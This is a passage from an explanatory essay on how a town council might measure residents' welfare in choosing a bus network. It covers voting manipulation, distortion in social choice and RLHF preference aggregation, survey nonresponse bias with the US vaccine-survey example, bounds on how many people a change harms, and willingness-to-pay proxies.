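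The count of a million networks doesn't depend on this assumption. If the council can learn a network's value only by asking about it, any network it leaves out might be the best. The assumption matters when the council already has a short description of everyone's values, such as the 210 numbers for routes and pairs, and wants a computer to find the best network. No known method does this quickly for every such description when there are many routes, but one would exist if P = NP.

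Beliefs of this kind can turn out to be wrong. In October 2026, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog *Computational Complexity* that OpenAI had announced a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a puzzle about setting switches to satisfy a list of rules must grow exponentially with the number of switches. Its refutation leaves P versus NP open. It also makes little difference to the town, because a computer can search a million networks in seconds once it has data on what they are worth to people. Collecting that data from 50,000 people is the slow part.

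This part can provably be slow whether or not P equals NP. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, studied auctions in which bidders may value a bundle of items at more or less than the sum of its parts. To describe her preferences over 30 items completely, a bidder would have to state more than a billion numbers. Nisan and Segal asked whether a cleverer procedure could use much less communication and still find the most valuable way to share out the items.

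In general, finding the best allocation provably takes as much communication as having one bidder describe all her preferences. Any procedure that finds it must also reveal prices for every bundle at which each bidder is content with what she gets. For every list of prices in which adding an item never makes a bundle cheaper, there are bidders for whom no other list would work. The procedure must therefore be able to convey any such list, which requires that much communication.

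Accepting an approximate answer doesn't reduce the communication needed by much. With two bidders, selling all the items together to the higher bidder always achieves at least half of the greatest possible value. With 40 items, guaranteeing more than half can require about 16 gigabytes of messages, even if both bidders are honest. Nisan and Segal calculated that this would take 164 years of continuous typing.

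These are worst cases, and Nisan and Segal also found cases that need much less communication. If the items are all identical, a good approximation takes very few messages. If items never make each other more valuable, in the precise sense economists call the substitutes property, one price per item is enough. Under a somewhat looser assumption, that each extra item adds less value the more a bidder already has, the amount of communication can still grow explosively. Segal extended the approach from auctions, which give different items to different people, to a large class of rules for collective choices, like the town's choice of a shared network. He found that people must likewise communicate enough to show that the chosen option is the best for each person within some limited set.

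### Reasons to lie and reasons not to bother

So far, everyone has answered honestly, but people can sometimes get a result they prefer by answering dishonestly. Suppose the council offers three networks and adopts the one that the most residents name as their favourite, keeping the old one if there is a tie for first place. The old and new networks are each the favourite of 20,000 residents, and a mixed network is the favourite of 10,000. One of those 10,000 prefers the new network to the old. If she answers honestly, the tie leaves her with the old network, but if she names the new one, it wins by one vote.

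Another voting rule might remove this temptation, but it would create others. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if at least three options can win and no one person always decides, any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings will sometimes let somebody get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. With only two networks, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. The theorem is closely related to Arrow's, but it concerns whether people report their rankings honestly.

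One solution is to draw a ballot at random and adopt that person's favourite, a rule known as random dictatorship. Lying can't help, because a ballot either has no effect or decides the outcome. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which treats the training of language models as a kind of election, uses random dictatorship as its main example of a rule that people can't manipulate. But the rule could give a town a network that one resident loves and almost everyone else hates.

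Ratings make lying easier. Suppose the council asks residents to score both networks from 0 to 10 and adds up the scores. A woman who would honestly give the new network 6 and the old one 5 can help the new one win by giving them 10 and 0 instead. If everyone does this, the totals show no more than a majority vote would, even though the council asked for ratings to learn how much people cared.

Payments can give people a reason to report their preferences honestly. Suppose the new network is worth $10 to Ann, and the other residents' reports add up to a $6 preference for the old one. The new network wins because of Ann's report, so the council charges her the $6 that the others lose. If it had been worth only $4 to her, she could still have won by claiming $10, but she would have paid $6 for a $4 benefit. Nisan and Segal describe how to add such payments to any procedure that finds the best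 outcome.

This scheme measures everything in dollars, so a rich resident's mild preference can outweigh a poor resident's strong one. It also fails if people cooperate. If Ann and a friend each claim that the new network is worth a million dollars to them, it would still be chosen if either report were removed. Neither report changes the result on its own, so neither person pays anything.

In a large town, though, a single answer rarely decides the outcome. If 50,000 other people each had an even chance of voting for either network, they would split exactly evenly about one time in 280. If each had a 51 percent chance of voting for the new network, an even split would happen about one time in six million. So when people don't know exactly how everyone else will vote, the expected gain from misreporting shrinks under many rules as the group grows.

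This works best when lying takes some effort, such as guessing which networks will be in close contention. It works less well for ratings, because exaggerating is easy and always pushes the total in the direction a resident wants. Groups can also mislead the council together. A large population doesn't protect against lying when a person's answer determines what she gets herself. If the council gives travel passes to everyone who says they can't afford the fare, each person gains as much from lying in a large town as in a small one.

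The same small odds give people little reason to learn about the choice. Suppose the better network is worth $200 to a resident. With a one in 280 chance of deciding the vote, she can expect to gain at most 71 cents from an evening spent studying the plans. With odds of one in six million, she can expect a tiny fraction of a cent. Economists call it rational ignorance when people stay uninformed because learning isn't worth the effort. Many people do inform themselves, out of interest or duty, but the council should expect careless answers from some others, especially if it asks a hundred questions.

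### What a vote leaves out

The council could give up on measuring strength of preference and hold a vote. To see what it would lose, suppose utility measures how strongly a person prefers something, on a scale from 0 to 1 that means the same for everybody. Fifty-one percent of residents value network A at 0.51 and network B at 0.49, and the other 49 percent value A at 0 and B at 1.

A wins the vote. Its average utility is 0.51 × 0.51 + 0.49 × 0 = 0.26, while B's is 0.51 × 0.49 + 0.49 × 1 = 0.74. Every ballot was honest and every resident well informed, but the town chose the network with about a third of B's utility because the ballots didn't record how strongly each resident preferred one network to the other.

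Distortion measures this loss as the average utility of the best option divided by the average utility of the option the method picks, in the worst case over all the utilities people might have. In the example, the ratio is 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a 2021 survey by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, gives a similar example in which the town divides evenly and the ratio is 3.

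The possible loss grows quickly with the number of options. The classical results assume that each person's utilities for the m options add up to 1, which is a convention for comparing people. Suppose the network with the most first choices wins. At least one in m residents put it first, and each of them values it at 1/m or more, because their average utility per option is 1/m and their favourite can't be below that. The winner's average utility across all residents is therefore at least 1/m². No option can average more than 1, so the distortion is at most m², or 400 for 20 networks.

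No rule that always picks the same winner from the same rankings can do much better. Suppose that 18 of the 20 networks are each the first choice of an eighteenth of the town, and that each of the other two is the second choice of half the town. People with very different utilities can produce these same rankings. If the council picks one of the 18, its supporters may value every network equally, at 1/20, while everyone else gets nothing from it. Its average utility is then 1/360, while half the town may value one of the second choices at 1/2, for an average of about 1/4, which is 90 times as much. If the council instead picks one of the second choices, that one may be nearly worthless and the other one good.

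| What the utilities are like | How the winner is chosen | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's add up to 1 | Most first choices | Order of m², the best possible without a lottery |
| Each person's add up to 1 | Points for each place in the ranking (the Borda count) | No limit |
| Each person's add up to 1 | The best lottery | Order of √m |
| Costs are distances | The best rule without a lottery | 3 |
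| Costs are distances | Favourite of one randomly chosen person | 3 − 2/n for n people |

There is no limit to how bad the Borda count's result can be, because it can elect an option nobody wants. If three networks are each the first choice of a third of the town and everyone ranks a fourth one second, the fourth can win on points even if nobody would benefit from it.

Lotteries help because they give every promising network some chance. They also don't need full rankings. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) reports that if people name only their top t of m options, the best lottery's distortion is on the order of m/t or √m, whichever is larger. For 20 networks, √m is about 4.5, so once residents have named their top five, ranking the other fifteen hardly improves the guarantee. But few councils would be willing to choose a bus network by lottery.

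The results that use distances apply when people dislike an option in proportion to how far it is from them. Suppose a town must choose between two sites for a bus station, A and B, which are one kilometre apart. Half the residents live beside B, and the other half live midway between the sites, a few steps nearer to A. The vote is tied. If the council picks A, the average distance to the station is 0.75 km, compared with 0.25 km for B. The best voting rule keeps this ratio at 3 or below, however many sites there are. Knowing something about how preferences are structured can therefore help more than asking many more questions.

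Distortion describes the worst set of utilities that fits the votes, so this work doesn't show that elections usually go badly. The council may have good reason to think its own town is very different from that worst case. The results also assume that we can compare utilities between people.

### When people answer at random

Asking people to vote somewhat randomly can recover the strength of their preferences, which an ordinary vote loses. Suppose each resident votes for a network with a probability equal to its utility for her. The 51 percent who barely prefer A vote for it only 51 percent of the time, while the others always vote for B. On average, A gets 26 percent of the votes and B gets 74 percent, matching their average utilities.

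People do answer less consistently when they don't care much, though not on purpose. Companies that train language models might hope to benefit from this, because they learn what users want mostly by showing them two answers to the same request and asking which is better. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes as "used by all of the leading labs". The company gives the answers scores that best fit the comparisons, as if one person had made them all. It then trains the model to produce high-scoring answers without changing its behavior too much.

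Users want different things, so the scores describe somebody who doesn't exist, whom Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call a "mythical user". They asked how much worse off real users could be, on average, than if the company had known their utilities. In their model, a user whose utilities for answers x and y are u(x) and u(y), each between 0 and 1, prefers x with probability

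σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The number β measures how strongly people's choices depend on differences in utility. If it is 0, everyone chooses at random, and if it is very large, everyone reliably picks what they like better, even when the difference is slight. When β is 5, a user picks the better answer 99.3 percent of the time if the difference in utility is 1, and 52.5 percent of the time if it is 0.02. In the vote between A and B, people with a β of 5 would choose B about 73 percent of the time, so B, the better network, would win.

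But σ flattens as differences grow, so weak preferences count for too much. A difference of 0.1 moves the probability 12 points above one half, while a difference of 1 moves it 49 points, only about four times as far. Many people with slight preferences can therefore cancel out a few with strong ones, even when the few have more at stake in total.

Gölz and colleagues used this to construct a case in which no method can succeed. In it, β = 5, and about 20 percent of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80 percent value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The two groups balance, so each answer wins exactly half of its comparisons against any other. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but collecting more comparisons, from any number of users, doesn't reveal which answer is special. If there are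 many answers, the company will therefore almost certainly miss it.

As the slight preference gets smaller, the loss in this example approaches a factor of

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.53 when β is 5. No method can guarantee to do better when each user makes a single comparison and there are many possible answers. If users make several comparisons each, an elaborate method might detect the group with strong preferences from the pattern of their answers, but the limit still holds for RLHF and most voting rules that people consider reasonable.

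A loss of this size is modest compared with the classical results, and it doesn't grow with the number of answers. Nash learning from human feedback achieves exactly this loss. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. Even the mixture that is best for users can't beat the chosen mixture more often than that, so the chosen mixture can't be too much worse for them.

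These results use people's inconsistency to measure how much they care, and assume that β is the same for everyone. Someone who is merely decisive would then look like someone with strong feelings. Edgeworth's attempt to measure pleasure by counting the differences a person can notice had a similar weakness.

### Why the usual training can do worse

RLHF compares single answers, not mixtures of them. If there is no limit on how much training can change the model, RLHF picks the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons, which is a version of the Borda count. Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is then at most the square of the unavoidable factor, or about 6.4 when β is 5. For large β, it can be at least about twice the unavoidable factor. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' comparisons, fits its scores in the same way, so the top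 model could be less useful to the average user than one below it.

RLHF can do much worse when the model has to stay close to its earlier behaviour. Suppose there are three answers, a, b and c, and almost every comparison involves c. Ninety-seven percent of users value c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0. The other 3 percent value b at 1 and the rest at 0. With β at 5, b beats c in 3.6 percent of comparisons, mostly because the 3 percent almost always choose it, while a beats c in only 3.2 percent. So b gets a higher score than a.

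This would do no harm if the model could give answer c. But suppose the original model almost never produced c, and the company doesn't let training change the model enough to produce it. The choice is then between a and b, and RLHF picks b, even though b's average utility is 0.03 and a's is 0.19. A direct comparison of a and b would have shown that most users prefer a, but hardly anyone made one. In the worst case, this kind of loss grows exponentially with β.

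In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue that RLHF is better than its reputation. They analysed a version that limits how extreme the scores can get, and traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model tends to give. If the two match, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for the best possible method, though it may be larger by a constant factor. Companies can therefore reduce the distortion by collecting comparisons of answers that the model produces.

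Even with a matching set of comparisons, RLHF can favour answers that few people want. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three equally common types of user rate summaries of different lengths.

| Length of summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
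| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but it wins about 50.3 percent of its comparisons, slightly more than the others. Types 1 and 3 prefer it to a short summary, and types 2 and 3 prefer it to a long one. In each case, the comparisons understate how much the remaining type dislikes it. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative to RLHF that skips the separate scoring step, therefore ranks the medium summary first.

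Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in real survey data. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues estimated how strongly Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each answer. The third answer won the largest share of its comparisons with the others, although each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average support across people. Changing how often each answer came up in the comparisons also changed the winner, which shouldn't happen if a method measures what people want.

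Users' average preferences provably cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons, however many are collected. Knowing which answers came from the same person helps, and even two comparisons per person allow a useful correction. If every type of user answers every question, training the model directly can find the best policy. But any method that does this reliably must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. Learning a separate set of scores for each type avoids this waste but takes more work.

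A company can also give different people different answers, which a town can't do with a bus network. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, designed a method that achieves the 2.53 guarantee for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap and each user makes one comparison. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the model is allowed to give it, the loss for that group almost disappears.

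The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. The program received only one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers used ratings they had held back to measure how well each group did. For the worst-off group, the best single choice was on average 1.08 times as good as what the method gave them, compared with 1.28 times for ordinary Nash learning. Both figures are far below the theoretical worst case, though choosing among four coffees is an easy test.

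### Asking a language model instead

The council could use a language model to answer its 9.5 million questions, which residents would find tedious. It would give the model a description of each resident, perhaps with a few of her real answers, and have it predict the rest. This would remove most of the time and effort of asking, and the model would have no personal stake in a bus stop that could lead to false answers.

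In a second, exploratory experiment, Brodkey and colleagues used a language model to produce invented respondents' ratings of six answers to a question. Because the researchers know every rating, they can calculate the best choice and test whether a method of combining preferences works. The council could learn whether real people would give those ratings only by comparing the model's predictions with residents' answers that the model hadn't seen.

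The result would depend on what the council compared. If 51 percent of residents prefer A, a model that predicts A for everybody gets the winner right but is wrong about almost half the town. A model that gets the percentages right for each neighbourhood may still fail to identify the woman who can't manage a twelve-minute walk. And if the model predicts only which network each person would choose, even perfect predictions would give the council only the 51 to 49 vote for A, and not the average utilities of 0.26 and 0.74.

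Searching all million networks would also favour those the model overrates. Suppose the networks were all equally good, and the model's estimates of their value had random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The network with the highest estimate would then look nearly five points better than it was, because it would be the one with the largest upward error. The council should therefore ask real residents about the networks with the highest estimates before it buys any buses.

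## Can averages and samples stand in for a judgement of each person?

The council could question 1,000 residents drawn at random rather than all 50,000. Comparing every pair of 20 networks would then take 190,000 answers instead of 9.5 million, and the council would lose very little accuracy.

If a share p of the town is satisfied with the buses, and the council asks n of its N residents at random, the typical error in the sample's share is

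√( p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ).

About 19 times out of 20, the sample's share will be within twice this distance of the true share, which is about 3 points if half the town is satisfied and the sample has 1,000 people. The size of the town affects only the last factor, which is 0.98 for a town of 50,000 and almost exactly 1 for a country of 50 million. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares sampling to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it well.

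| Population | Random answers needed for a margin of 3 points | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 341 | 68% |
| 5,000 | 880 | 18% |
| 50,000 | 1,045 | 2% |
| 50 million | 1,067 | 0.002% |

Judging everyone individually would take a thousand times as much work in the country as in the town, but estimating the share of people who are satisfied takes only 22 more answers. In a village of 500, an equally precise estimate requires questioning two-thirds of the people.

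A sample can also estimate an average gain. In the pleasure column of the bus table, the new network added 9,000 points, or 0.18 per resident. If 1,000 randomly chosen residents could report their gains and losses in those points, their average would usually be within 0.10 of the true one. The council could be fairly confident that total pleasure had risen, although it knew nothing about the other 49,000 people. Individual mistakes would mostly cancel, as long as residents were as likely to overstate a gain as to understate it. But asking more people would not remove a mistake that everyone makes in the same direction.

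### Knowing what usually happens

Goodin (1995), in *Government house utilitarianism*, argued that knowing what will happen "most often to most people" is enough for public decisions. Officials know only this, while private individuals usually know a lot about their own circumstances. Officials therefore cannot work out what is best for each person, but they can choose a general rule.

Goodin's example is a law that makes people wear seat belts. A few people will die because a belt traps them in a burning car, when the crash would otherwise have thrown them clear. Officials can't know who these people are, but they know that belts save far more people than they kill. They have to make one rule for everybody, so they need the total number of lives saved and lost.

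He also thought general rules were good in themselves. People can predict what such rules will require and plan around them. If the rules are few and simple, people can remember and apply them without much policing. For these reasons, he thought utilitarianism was a better guide for governments than for individuals.

A bus network resembles a general rule, since the council can't run a different one for each resident. But a seat belt law is easier to justify by averages. Before a crash, nobody knows which few drivers a belt will kill, so the law improves every driver's chances as far as anyone can tell, and each driver can accept it for her own sake. A woman whose bus stop is about to close already knows that she will lose. The council can see this from its map, so it can't claim to know only the average effect.

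Goodin acknowledged that totals don't show who loses, and that officials' lack of detailed knowledge doesn't force them to be utilitarians. His argument shows that a council that cares about total welfare can often manage with averages, but it doesn't give the woman at the closed stop a reason to accept total welfare as the standard.

### Who answers

Now suppose the council puts its questionnaire online and 25,000 residents reply. That is half the town and 25 times the size of the random sample. But residents decide whether to reply, and those who like the buses may be slightly more willing to.

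Meng found an exact formula for the resulting error. The average among the people who replied differs from the average for the whole town by

ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the share of residents who replied, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers that all residents would give. The correlation ρ between replying and being satisfied is zero if satisfied and dissatisfied residents are equally likely to reply, and positive if satisfied residents reply more often.

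To derive the formula, let R be 1 for residents who reply and 0 for the rest, and let G be 1 for satisfied residents and 0 for the rest. The average of G among those who reply is E[RG]/E[R]. Subtracting the town's average, E[G], leaves Cov(R, G)/f. The covariance is ρ times the standard deviations of R and G, √(f(1 − f)) and σ, which gives Meng's formula. The derivation assumes that people's answers are accurate, but it assumes nothing about why they reply.

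Suppose half the town is satisfied, so σ is 0.5, and ρ is 0.05. Since half the residents replied, the middle factor is 1, and the error is 0.05 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5 points. A small difference in reply rates is enough to produce this error. If 52.5 percent of satisfied residents reply and 47.5 percent of dissatisfied ones do, 52.5 percent of the replies will be favourable.

The typical error of a random sample of n people is about 0.5/√n, or 0.025 when n is 400. So the 25,000 replies are about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people. With the same correlation, replies from half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, would also be no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

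The council is unlikely to notice the mistake, because the usual formula gives a margin of error of only about 0.6 percentage points for 25,000 replies. The council would confidently announce that most residents were satisfied when only half were. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

Researchers can't calculate ρ from the replies alone, because they have no answers from the people who didn't reply. They have to learn the true average some other way and work backwards, as Meng did with a large survey from before the 2016 American presidential election. He estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between whether voters reported a preference and whether they supported Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1 percent of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

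Drawing names at random doesn't fully solve the problem, because some of the people drawn won't answer. If 600 of the council's 1,000 answer, and the correlation among those 1,000 is again 0.05, the error from who answers is about 2 points, on top of the ordinary sampling error. If interviewers went back until 900 had answered and the correlation stayed the same, this error would fall to about 0.8 points. The council would probably do better spending money on return visits than on advertising the online questionnaire, particularly because the hardest people to reach may include those who can't get around without a bus.

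### American vaccine surveys

In early 2021, several surveys asked American adults whether they had had a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The government's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was also counting doses, so researchers could check the surveys' results against its count. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three of these surveys in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*.

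| Survey | Replies | How it found people | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Facebook users | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 every two weeks | Addresses with a known email or mobile number | 14 points too high |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post from random addresses | About 4 points too high |

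The largest error was in the Delphi–Facebook survey, which estimated 70 percent when the CDC's figure was 53 percent (Harvard, 2021). In April, that survey's weekly replies were only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. A random sample of 10 would typically be off by about 16 percentage points, but nobody would trust a sample that small. The smallest survey's margins of error included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

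About one American adult in a thousand answered the Delphi–Facebook survey each week. With so small a share, a correlation of only about 0.01 between answering and being vaccinated is enough, under Meng's formula, to produce an error of 17 percentage points.

Education is part of the explanation. People without a four-year degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and their share of the Delphi–Facebook sample was nearly 20 percentage points too low. Statisticians often correct for this by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. Delphi–Facebook did so for age and gender but not for education or race. The Census survey adjusted for all four, but its vaccination estimate was still more than ten percentage points too high in late May, so the people who answered must have differed from others in ways that these categories missed.

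Careful recruitment seems to have mattered more. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to people on its panel who had none at home. Only 21 of the 995 respondents in one wave had received them, but leaving those 21 out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point. When Bradley and colleagues adjusted that wave's answers only for age and gender, as Delphi–Facebook had done, the estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for Delphi–Facebook's estimate at the time.

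The errors of the two large surveys grew over the months, so both exaggerated how fast vaccination was spreading. If the errors had stayed constant, the surveys would still have measured the change correctly. A council that runs the same online questionnaire every year could similarly exaggerate a change in satisfaction with its buses.

The CDC's count may have been slightly wrong. If it was off by 5 percent, Delphi–Facebook's error was between 14 and 20 points, which hardly changes the conclusion. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* later found the same pattern in India. It compared a survey that typically had 25,000 replies with one that had 2,700. The larger survey was too high by 37 points on average and the smaller one by 14.

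Smaller surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues found that two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys missed the CDC's figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys and found that 29 differed from the official vaccination rate by more than chance would explain. The median error was 9.8 percentage points.

Researchers discovered these errors because somebody had counted the doses, but nobody has a count of satisfied residents. The council could ask people whether they hold a travel pass and compare their answers with the number of passes it has issued. If the two differ, the people who replied aren't typical of the town. Even if they match, the replies could be misleading about satisfaction, since pass holders who reply may be happier with the buses than pass holders who don't.

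### How many people lose?

Suppose the council avoids all these problems and knows that exactly 50 percent of residents are satisfied under the old network and 60 percent would be under the new one. The number of satisfied residents would rise from 25,000 to 30,000. The council still doesn't know how many residents would be worse off, that is, satisfied under the old network but not under the new one.

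We can't observe the same resident under both networks at once. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) worked out what we can still learn about the fraction harmed, the share of people who are worse off under a change than they would have been without it. Each resident belongs to one of four groups, and very different mixes of these groups can produce the same totals.

| Satisfied under | If as few as possible lose | If as many as possible lose |
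|---|---|---|
| Both networks | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| Only the old one | 0 | 20,000 |
| Only the new one | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Neither | 20,000 | 0 |

In both columns, 25,000 people are satisfied under the old network and 30,000 under the new one. At most 20,000 people can lose from the change, because everyone who loses is dissatisfied under the new network and only 20,000 people are. The number who lose could also be zero, because more people are satisfied under the new network than under the old one.

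The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares satisfied under the old and new networks, and h the fraction harmed. Everyone harmed was satisfied before and is dissatisfied after, so h can't exceed either p₀ or 1 − p₁. And if the satisfied share falls, at least that many people must have lost. So

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

Someone who judges only by total satisfaction can ignore h, because the total rises by 5,000 in both columns. But h matters to someone who thinks a gain to one resident doesn't fully make up for an equal loss to another.

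### What more data can and can't do

The council can narrow the range by looking at different kinds of residents separately. Suppose satisfaction falls from 80 to 30 percent in the half of the town that loses many of its stops, and rises from 20 to 90 percent in the other half. The averages for the whole town are still 50 and 60 percent.

| | Satisfied, old network | Satisfied, new network | Fewest who could lose | Most who could lose |
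|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half (25,000) | 20,000 | 7,500 | 12,500 | 17,500 |
| Second half (25,000) | 5,000 | 22,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Whole town | 25,000 | 30,000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |

At least 12,500 people, a quarter of the town, would lose from the new service, although the town-wide average did not show that anyone would. If the council could keep the old service in the first half of the town and introduce the new one only in the second, at most 2,500 people would be worse off than they are now.

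*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (Liang and Wu, 2025) shows that dividing people more finely never widens the range. It also shows that a council needs at most four groups, if it chooses the right ones, to get the narrowest range its information allows. For the lower limit, the council has to separate the kinds of people whose satisfaction falls on average from the kinds whose satisfaction rises. For the upper limit, it has to separate the kinds for whom p₀ and p₁ sum to more than 1 from the rest. Combining these two divisions gives the four groups.

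More data of the same kind doesn't close the gap. Questioning more people would reduce the council's sampling error, but the 12,500 and 20,000 in the example already assume there is none. Kallus proved that the fraction harmed remains unknown "even given infinite data", with rare exceptions. Those exceptions require that, within each group the change affects, everyone would fare the same under at least one of the networks. For example, if nobody in a neighbourhood was satisfied with the old buses, nobody there can lose by this measure.

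Asking the same residents before and after the change would help. But a woman who was satisfied last year and isn't now may have developed a bad hip, which might have made her dissatisfied with the old buses too. The council can count her as harmed by the new network only if it assumes that her answer would have stayed the same without the change.

Researchers sometimes get a single number by assuming that a person's satisfaction with one network is unrelated to her satisfaction with the other. For the whole town, this gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent, or 10,000 people, which is too low because at least 12,500 lose. Making the same assumption within each half gives 14,000 + 500 = 14,500, which is possible, but dividing the town further might rule that out too. Liang and Wu object that such assumptions are untestable. A weaker assumption is that, within each half, people who like one network are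 at least as likely as those who don't to like the other. In that case, at most 14,500 could lose, but nobody can test this assumption directly either.

### Job counselling in France

Kallus applied his method to data from a French experiment with unemployed people. Some got the standard service, some got extra counselling from the public employment service, and some got it from private firms. The outcome was whether they found work within six months.

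He imagined a government that replaces private counselling with public counselling. On average, this would slightly increase the number of people who find work, and it might save money, so it looks like an easy decision. It would still harm people who would find work with private counselling but not with public counselling.

The overall results alone were consistent with the change harming nobody. When Kallus also used what the researchers had recorded about each person before the experiment, the smallest possible number of people harmed rose above zero, and it stayed above zero after he allowed for sampling error. So the change would harm somebody, even though the average improved. The same was true of moving people from the standard service to either kind of counselling.

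The range stayed wide because the recorded characteristics didn't predict very well who would find work. Kallus also couldn't identify which people the change would harm. He suggests starting with the kinds of people who do no better, or do worse, on average. His result measures only whether someone has a job within six months, so it doesn't count someone as harmed if they find work just as quickly but in a worse job.

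### Should a hidden loss count?

Statisticians disagree about whether decisions should depend on the number of people harmed when nobody can observe that number. The dispute has mostly concerned medicine. On the counterfactual view, a drug harms a patient if he dies with it and would have lived without it. On the interventionist view, a drug does harm if, in some group that doctors can identify, more people would die with it than without it.

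Suppose 50 out of every 100 patients die without a drug and 40 die with it. The drug might save 10 people and kill nobody, or it might save 30 and kill 20. An experiment would give the same results either way. A doctor who thinks that killing a patient is twice as bad as failing to save one would use the drug in the first case but withhold it in the second, since 30 − 2 × 20 is negative, even though 10 more patients would then die.

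Sarvet and Stensrud's *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) makes this point in general terms. When the outcome is death, more people will usually die under a policy chosen on counterfactual grounds. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn have called the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided".

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who defend the approach, replied with an imaginary drug. It cuts men's death rate by 28 percentage points in an experiment, which could be true even if the drug killed nobody. Mueller and Pearl combined this result with imaginary records of men who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, and calculated that it would kill 21 percent of men. They concluded that good decisions require counterfactual reasoning.

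Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answered that the comparison was unfair because Mueller and Pearl had used the extra records only in the counterfactual analysis. A doctor can use the same records to compare men who would choose the drug with men who wouldn't. The drug lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points among those who would choose it, and raises it by 70 points among the 30 percent who wouldn't. All the harm is in this second group, since 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The doctor can therefore find the harm and learn whom not to treat just by comparing the groups.

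They then proved that, under Mueller and Pearl's assumptions, the two approaches always detect harm in the same cases. The bus example shows why, since the minimum of 12,500 losers equals the fall in the number of satisfied people in the first half of town, from 20,000 to 7,500. The council can see that fall without asking how any resident would have fared under the other network.

The other 7,500 people who might lose, up to 5,000 in the first half and 2,500 in the second, remain in dispute. Dawid compared such hidden groups to an "imaginary can-opener", after the joke about a shipwrecked economist who opens his tins by assuming that he has one. He asked how we can learn anything about the real world by reasoning about the people a change would harm if nothing observable identifies them.

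This is a good reason not to let a guess about the 7,500 decide between the networks. Otherwise, two councils with identical evidence could reach opposite decisions by guessing differently. But it is a weaker reason to think these people's losses don't matter, because which groups a council can identify depends partly on what it has recorded. Before the council divided the town in two, it couldn't have identified any group that would lose, yet at least 12,500 people would still have lost.

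## How well do the usual substitutes for welfare work?

Even with a perfect random sample, the council might not know what to ask people. Governments have the same problem when they compare policies, so they usually use a proxy, something they can observe in place of welfare. British officials use three main ones: what people would pay for a policy's effects, how many years of healthy life it adds, and how it changes people's ratings of their life satisfaction.

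### What people would pay

Officials can sometimes infer from behaviour how much people would pay for something. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), its handbook for comparing policies, suggests valuing green space by comparing house prices in areas with more and less of it. For a free park, officials can estimate the time and money people spend getting there. They can also ask people in a survey how much they would pay, but only if there is no robust evidence from behaviour, because survey answers are often biased or inconsistent.

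All these amounts are in pounds, so the council can add them up. Adding them treats a pound as worth the same to everyone, which sets aside the problem of comparing one person's gain with another's.

Suppose the council can put a new stop on only one of two streets. A cleaner who earns £15,000 a year would pay up to £2 a week to have it on her street, and a lawyer who earns £60,000 would pay up to £8 to have it on his. If the council goes by how much each would pay, the lawyer gets the stop. But the cleaner may want it more and offer less only because she needs the money for food.

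The Green Book lets officials correct for this by multiplying each group's gains and losses by

(median income in the country / median income in the group)^1.3,

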